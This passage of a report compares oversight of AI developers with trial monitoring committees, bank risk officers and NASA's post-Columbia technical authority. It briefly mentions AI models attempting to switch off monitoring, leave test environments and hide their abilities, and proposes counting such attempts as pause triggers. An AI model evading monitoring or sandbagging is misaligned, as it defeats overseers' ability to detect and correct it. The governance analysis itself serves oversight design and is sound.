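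The trial's planners set statistical limits in advance to guide this decision, because repeated checks would otherwise produce too many false alarms. If a drug has no effect and the committee applies the usual 5% standard at five evenly spaced checks, it has about a 14% chance of seeing a "significant" difference at least once. Stricter limits at each check bring the overall chance back to 5%. Setting the limits in advance also makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

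One of the best-known examples is the Women's Health Initiative trial of oestrogen plus progestin, hormones that many doctors prescribed to women after menopause. The trial enrolled 16,608 women and was due to last eight and a half years. Its planners had set a limit for breast cancer and created an index that combined the main benefits and harms. In May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, the breast cancer figures crossed the limit and the index indicated overall harm. The committee recommended stopping the trial, and its sponsor, the US National Institutes of Health, stopped it in July.

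| | Hormones | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 8,506 | 8,102 |
| Invasive breast cancers | 166 | 124 |
| Share of women affected | 1.95% | 1.53% |

The difference was about eight extra cases a year for every 10,000 women, too few for any single doctor to have noticed. Doctors have since argued about how far the findings apply to younger women, but the committee had to decide whether the women in this trial should keep taking the pills.

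Like Axon's ethics board, the committee could only recommend, but it was in a much stronger position. It had the data itself, whereas before the Hugging Face attack OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee largely depended on managers to tell it about problems. The sponsor had also accepted the limits before anyone knew the results. A developer could copy both features when it starts using a model internally. For example, it could write down how many attempts to switch off monitoring would trigger a pause, and send the counts directly to an outside group.

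This would work less well for AI than for drugs. The hormone trial had a placebo group, so the committee could tell how many cancers would have occurred anyway, but an AI developer seldom has such a comparison. A committee that meets every few months would also have been too slow to catch the Hugging Face attack. An automatic system would have to stop the model first, and the committee could then decide whether to allow a restart. Numerical limits also need events that happen often enough to count, such as blocked attempts to leave a test environment, so they are of little use against a catastrophe that comes without such warnings.

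## Chief risk officers in banks and safety engineers at NASA

Nobody has a good measure of how much harm medical boards prevent, but researchers have better data on banks, because banks publish their profits and bad loans and investors reprice their shares every day. Banks have employed chief risk officers since the 1990s. These officers monitor the risks that traders and lenders take across the whole business, which puts them in the second line of the three lines model. NASA has no comparable statistics, but investigators examined its safety staff's work in detail after it lost two space shuttles.

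### Stronger risk oversight and smaller losses

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. Together they held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. By 2008 all of them had a chief risk officer, so it would have told the researchers little to ask only whether the post existed. They built an index of the strength of risk oversight from six facts:

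- whether the company has a chief risk officer
- whether that person is an executive officer
- whether they are among the five best-paid executives
- their pay, without stock and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee meets more often than the average one

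A statistical method called principal component analysis then combined the six into the single score that best captures how companies differ on them, so the researchers didn't have to choose the weights. Pay is a rough measure of power, and companies have to disclose it only for their five best-paid executives. If the risk officer was not one of them, the researchers assumed pay just below that of the fifth.

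The main measure was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Companies with a higher score in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. A score one standard deviation higher went with tail risk about 10.6% lower, such as an average fall of 7.2% instead of 8%. From 1995 to 2010, the difference was between 5.4% and 13.2%, depending on the statistical model.

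Part of the benefit came from the board's committee. Ellul and Yerramilli examined the officer's relative pay and the committee's quality separately. Higher relative pay for the officer was mainly associated with higher profits during the crisis, while an experienced and active committee was mainly associated with lower tail risk and fewer bad loans. It is also unclear how the stronger companies avoided losses. They seemed to have held fewer of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the especially large holdings of the biggest companies.

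As with AI safety officers, the companies that appoint a powerful risk officer may be the ones that were already cautious. Some of the study's results support this explanation. Companies with high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker oversight in the following decade and did not strengthen it more than other companies, which suggests that their attitude to risk was hard to change.

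Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with this partly by comparing each company with itself in different years, which removes the effect of a permanent risk culture. They also looked at how much other companies of similar size had strengthened their oversight between 1998 and 2000. They reasoned that those changes could lead a company to improve its own oversight but should not affect its risk years later in any other way. The link with lower tail risk remained. That assumption may not hold, however, because companies of similar size often share lines of business and attract similar attention from regulators. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changes in companies' appetite for risk cannot entirely explain their results.

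### Officers who report to the board

The index does not include the officer's reporting line. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) identifies it for 85 mostly large American banks. In 2006, only seven of these banks had a chief risk officer who reported directly to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. The paper then examines the banks' performance from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank lost 26% of its share value.

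| Arrangement in 2006 | Share return in the crisis, in percentage points | Return on equity, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Officer reports to the board | 24 higher | 10 higher |
| Officer reports to the chief executive | 28 lower | 17 lower |
| Officer sits on the executive board | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Bank has a risk committee | 31 lower | 24 lower |
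| Each meeting of that committee per year | 5 higher | 5 higher |

These figures come from models that control for features such as a bank's size and capital. They suggest that who an officer reports to matters more than whether the officer is a top executive. Taken together, the committee results imply that a bank with a committee would have needed six or seven meetings a year to match the share return of a similar bank without one, but the average committee met about four times.

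The differences are very large, but they depend on a few banks. If one of the seven banks with a board-reporting officer had returned 70 points less for some unrelated reason, the average for the seven would have fallen by 10 points. The reporting lines already existed in 2006, so the crisis cannot have caused them, but a prudent board might both require the risk officer to report to it and keep the bank out of trouble in other ways. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid statistical method for ruling this out. They also warn that a more powerful officer may reduce a bank's returns in normal times.

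### How risk officers may have encouraged risk

In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin take a much less favourable view of risk officers. Many banks appointed them around the turn of the century, when regulators introduced policies to control risk-taking. The banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a borrower's ability to repay) then rose sharply. The sociologists argue that the officers contributed to this increase in two ways.

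One was the officers' own idea of their job, which was to maximise risk-adjusted returns (profit relative to the risk taken) rather than to minimise risk. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell explains that officers came to see a bank's safety margin as a waste of shareholders' money, and derivatives as a way to raise risk to the permitted limit.

Suppose a bank is allowed to put up to $100 million at risk and currently has $70 million at risk. An officer who wants to minimise risk will leave the remaining $30 million unused, while one who wants the best return will look for derivatives to use it up. If the true figures are 20% higher than the bank's models estimate, the first officer's bank has $84 million at risk, which is still within its limit, while the second's has $120 million at risk, which is $20 million over.

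The other way was moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to behave badly afterwards. Once a bank had appointed a risk officer, its other managers may have become less careful. Schuett and colleagues had a similar worry about ethics boards.

The University of Toronto, where Pernell worked when the study appeared, overstated the evidence by comparing the appointments to giving a fire warden's job to a pyromaniac. A bank that planned to trade more derivatives had a good reason to hire a risk officer first, so the plan could have caused the appointment. Consistent with this, Ellul and Yerramilli found stronger oversight at companies with larger derivatives trading operations. Banks also use derivatives to protect themselves against losses, so larger holdings do not always mean more danger.

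Both lines of research may be right, because Pernell and her colleagues studied the appointment of officers, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong oversight was. A weak officer could reassure colleagues without restraining them, while a strong one could do both. Neither study tests this explanation directly. The bank officers seem to have started promoting derivatives on their own initiative, whereas US federal chief AI officers have formal instructions to promote the technology they control.

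### Banks that the law forced to change

After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors by July 2015. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer by January 2015. The committee had to be separate from other committees, meet at least once a quarter and have an independent chair.

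This gave researchers a better test, because some banks made the change only when the law forced them to. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) compared those banks with others that were subject to the same law but already complied when it passed. If the new committees and officers reduced risk, risk should have fallen more at the banks that had to add them. The paper also compared banks just above and below the $10 billion threshold, using banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets.

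They found no evidence that the committees or officers reduced risk. According to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023), they ran 120 versions of the analysis with five measures of risk, including tail risk and bad loans. About 4 versions showed a significant fall in risk, 17 a significant rise and 99 no significant effect. If the rules had no effect and each version used the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about three significant results in each direction. There were more increases than that, but because the versions overlap, the 17 increases are far from independent findings.

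This design supports a causal claim better than the earlier studies do, but the claim is narrower. It covers only banks that had not chosen oversight before the law imposed it, and such banks might appoint whoever satisfies the regulator. The evidence is weaker for officers than for committees, because too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold for the second comparison. Finally, the data end in 2018, after several fairly calm years for American banks, so officers whose main value is in a crisis would have had little chance to show it.

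A risk committee could also be useful without making a bank safer on average. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, by Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, argues that a committee's main job is to check that management's figures on risk are reliable. Directors who trust the figures may then reasonably let the bank take more risk. The researchers found no reduction in risk at banks that set up a committee because the law required it. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had lower tail risk, although their share prices varied more from day to day. Within this voluntary group, banks whose committees had more expertise in risk also had fewer bad assets and earned more for the risk they took. This fits Ellul and Yerramilli's results on experienced committees, but the banks that chose to have a committee may have differed from other banks in many ways.

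The same researchers interviewed the chairs of 14 risk committees, each for more than an hour. The chairs described active monitoring and valued direct access to senior risk staff, but complained that regulatory compliance took up much of their agenda and left less time to monitor and advise. Medical boards that concentrate on consent forms have a similar problem.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Banking Dive reports that Silicon Valley Bank, which had $212 billion in assets, did not have a chief risk officer for much of 2022. The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and a high proportion of its deposits were uninsured. In March 2023, depositors rushed to withdraw their money and the bank collapsed.

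The Federal Reserve's review of April 2023, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, came to four main conclusions. The bank's directors and managers had failed to manage its risks. Supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. When supervisors did find problems, they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. And the Federal Reserve's lighter approach to banks of this kind, after Congress relaxed the law in 2018, had made supervision less effective. The review did not make the vacancy in the chief risk officer's post a main cause.

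The vacancy also seems less likely to be the main explanation because the bank had repeatedly broken its own limits on interest rate risk since 2017, when it had a chief risk officer. In April 2022 it changed its assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits. The calculated risk fell and the bank no longer appeared to break the limit, although it still held the same bonds. Executives' pay depended on short-term profits and share returns, with no measure of risk.

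A strong officer might have challenged the new assumptions and warned the directors, but the directors could have asked about the limits themselves. Supervisors had also identified many of the problems, but nobody made the bank fix them in time. When it failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The long vacancy therefore looks more like a symptom of poor governance than the cause of the collapse.

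### The Columbia accident

NASA already had safety staff when it lost the space shuttle Columbia, but they depended on the programme they were supposed to check. During the launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers asked three times for pictures that might show the damage, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

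The independent Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in August 2003 that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Foam had come loose on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which there were usable pictures. Because those shuttles had returned safely, managers gradually stopped treating it as a threat to safety. In October 2002 a piece of foam damaged one of the booster rockets, and NASA launched two more shuttles, the second of which was Columbia, before it had solved the problem.

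Safety staff attended the meetings where engineers and managers discussed the damage to the wing, but did not challenge their reasoning. The board found structural reasons for this silence. The shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work, and the safety staff had less information and weaker analytical resources than the engineers whose conclusions they had to judge. The case met the first of the five conditions for preventing a bad decision, because the matter had reached the reviewers, but they were poorly equipped to recognise the danger and badly placed to object.

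NASA had received a similar warning in 1986, when a presidential commission investigating the loss of the shuttle Challenger recommended a safety office independent of NASA's programmes. NASA set up the office at its headquarters but gave it no direct authority over shuttle safety, and safety staff still relied on programmes and local centres for funding. In 2003, the Columbia board concluded that this arrangement had not met the commission's intent.

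### An independent technical authority

The Columbia board therefore recommended transferring specific decisions out of the shuttle programme to an independent technical engineering authority. This body would:

- set the technical standards and be the only one able to grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a standard
- decide which unexpected events count as anomalies
- analyse hazards across the whole shuttle
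- verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch

The board wanted NASA headquarters to fund the authority directly and give it no responsibility for costs or schedules. It also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own budget and direct authority over all the shuttle's safety staff. Under this system, the shuttle's managers could not have decided on their own that the foam strike of October 2002 was acceptable.

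NASA first made its chief engineer the technical authority. In 2006 it spread the role across its field centres, where engineers and safety specialists now hold it, with funding separate from the programmes they review. Doctors have a similar role for health matters. NASA also created an engineering and safety centre that can run its own tests, so reviewers no longer have to rely entirely on a programme's data.

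NASA's rules now separate three decisions about a remaining risk to people's safety, which a company can combine under ISO/IEC 42001. The technical authority must agree that the risk is acceptable, the people exposed to it must consent, and the programme manager must formally accept it. If a manager and a technical authority disagree, the dispute goes up both reporting lines, if necessary to the head of NASA.

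The new system faced a public test in June 2006. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam on part of the tank might still come loose. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal because they thought the danger was mainly to the vehicle. Discovery returned safely.

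Unlike in 2003, senior people objected before the launch, and their objections reached the person who made the decision. But the technical authority could not halt the flight against the administrator's wishes. Even a launch with a 1 in 20 chance of disaster would usually succeed, so the safe return does not show that Griffin was right.

The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another loss, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights. At that rate, it would have had about a 68% chance of completing 22 more flights without a loss. NASA also redesigned parts of the tank and began inspecting shuttles in orbit, so even a clear fall in accidents would not have shown what the technical authority contributed.

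Later reviewers found that the separation was difficult to maintain. In 2017, fourteen years after Columbia, GAO examined the programmes for NASA's new Moon rocket and capsule and found that some officials held both technical authority and programme duties. The board had wanted to separate these jobs, but the officials who held both had to weigh safety against cost and schedule. GAO recommended that NASA stop combining the roles.

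### How far the lessons apply to AI companies

Bank researchers can measure losses far better than AI researchers can. Ellul and Yerramilli had 16 years of share prices for dozens of companies, and many banks suffered in the same crisis. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index covers only nine AI developers, and serious AI accidents are rare. A developer's share price would be a poor substitute for accident data, because its model could badly hurt people who have no connection with the company and cannot make it pay. Even for banks, share prices measure investors' losses, not the cost of a failure to taxpayers or borrowers.

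Banks also have supervisors with legal power. Examiners can demand documents, order changes and help close a failing bank, so managers know that an examiner may later read the risk officer's warning. The European Commission's AI Office has had comparable powers only since August 2026. In the United States, frontier developers mostly answer to state disclosure laws and a voluntary accord. Silicon Valley Bank's 31 unresolved findings show that such powers achieve little if supervisors are slow to use them. NASA resembles an AI company more closely than a bank does in this respect, because no outside regulator could ground the shuttle and the head of the organisation that wanted to fly made the final decision.

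Banking and spaceflight also have more settled methods. Banks routinely estimate how much they could lose if interest rates rise, and NASA's engineers list the ways each critical part can fail. These methods can still mislead people. To assess the damage to Columbia's wing, engineers used a computer model based on tests with pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam that hit it. But a reviewer could have pointed out this flaw and asked for a test with a larger piece. The accident board later ran such a test, firing foam at a wing panel, and it made a large hole.

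A reviewer who suspects that an AI model is hiding its abilities has no equally accepted test to ask for. A technical authority for AI also has few established standards to enforce. NASA's engineers could refuse to waive a written requirement that was older than the launch. OpenAI, by contrast, was still rewriting its rules for Critical models a few weeks before it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient.
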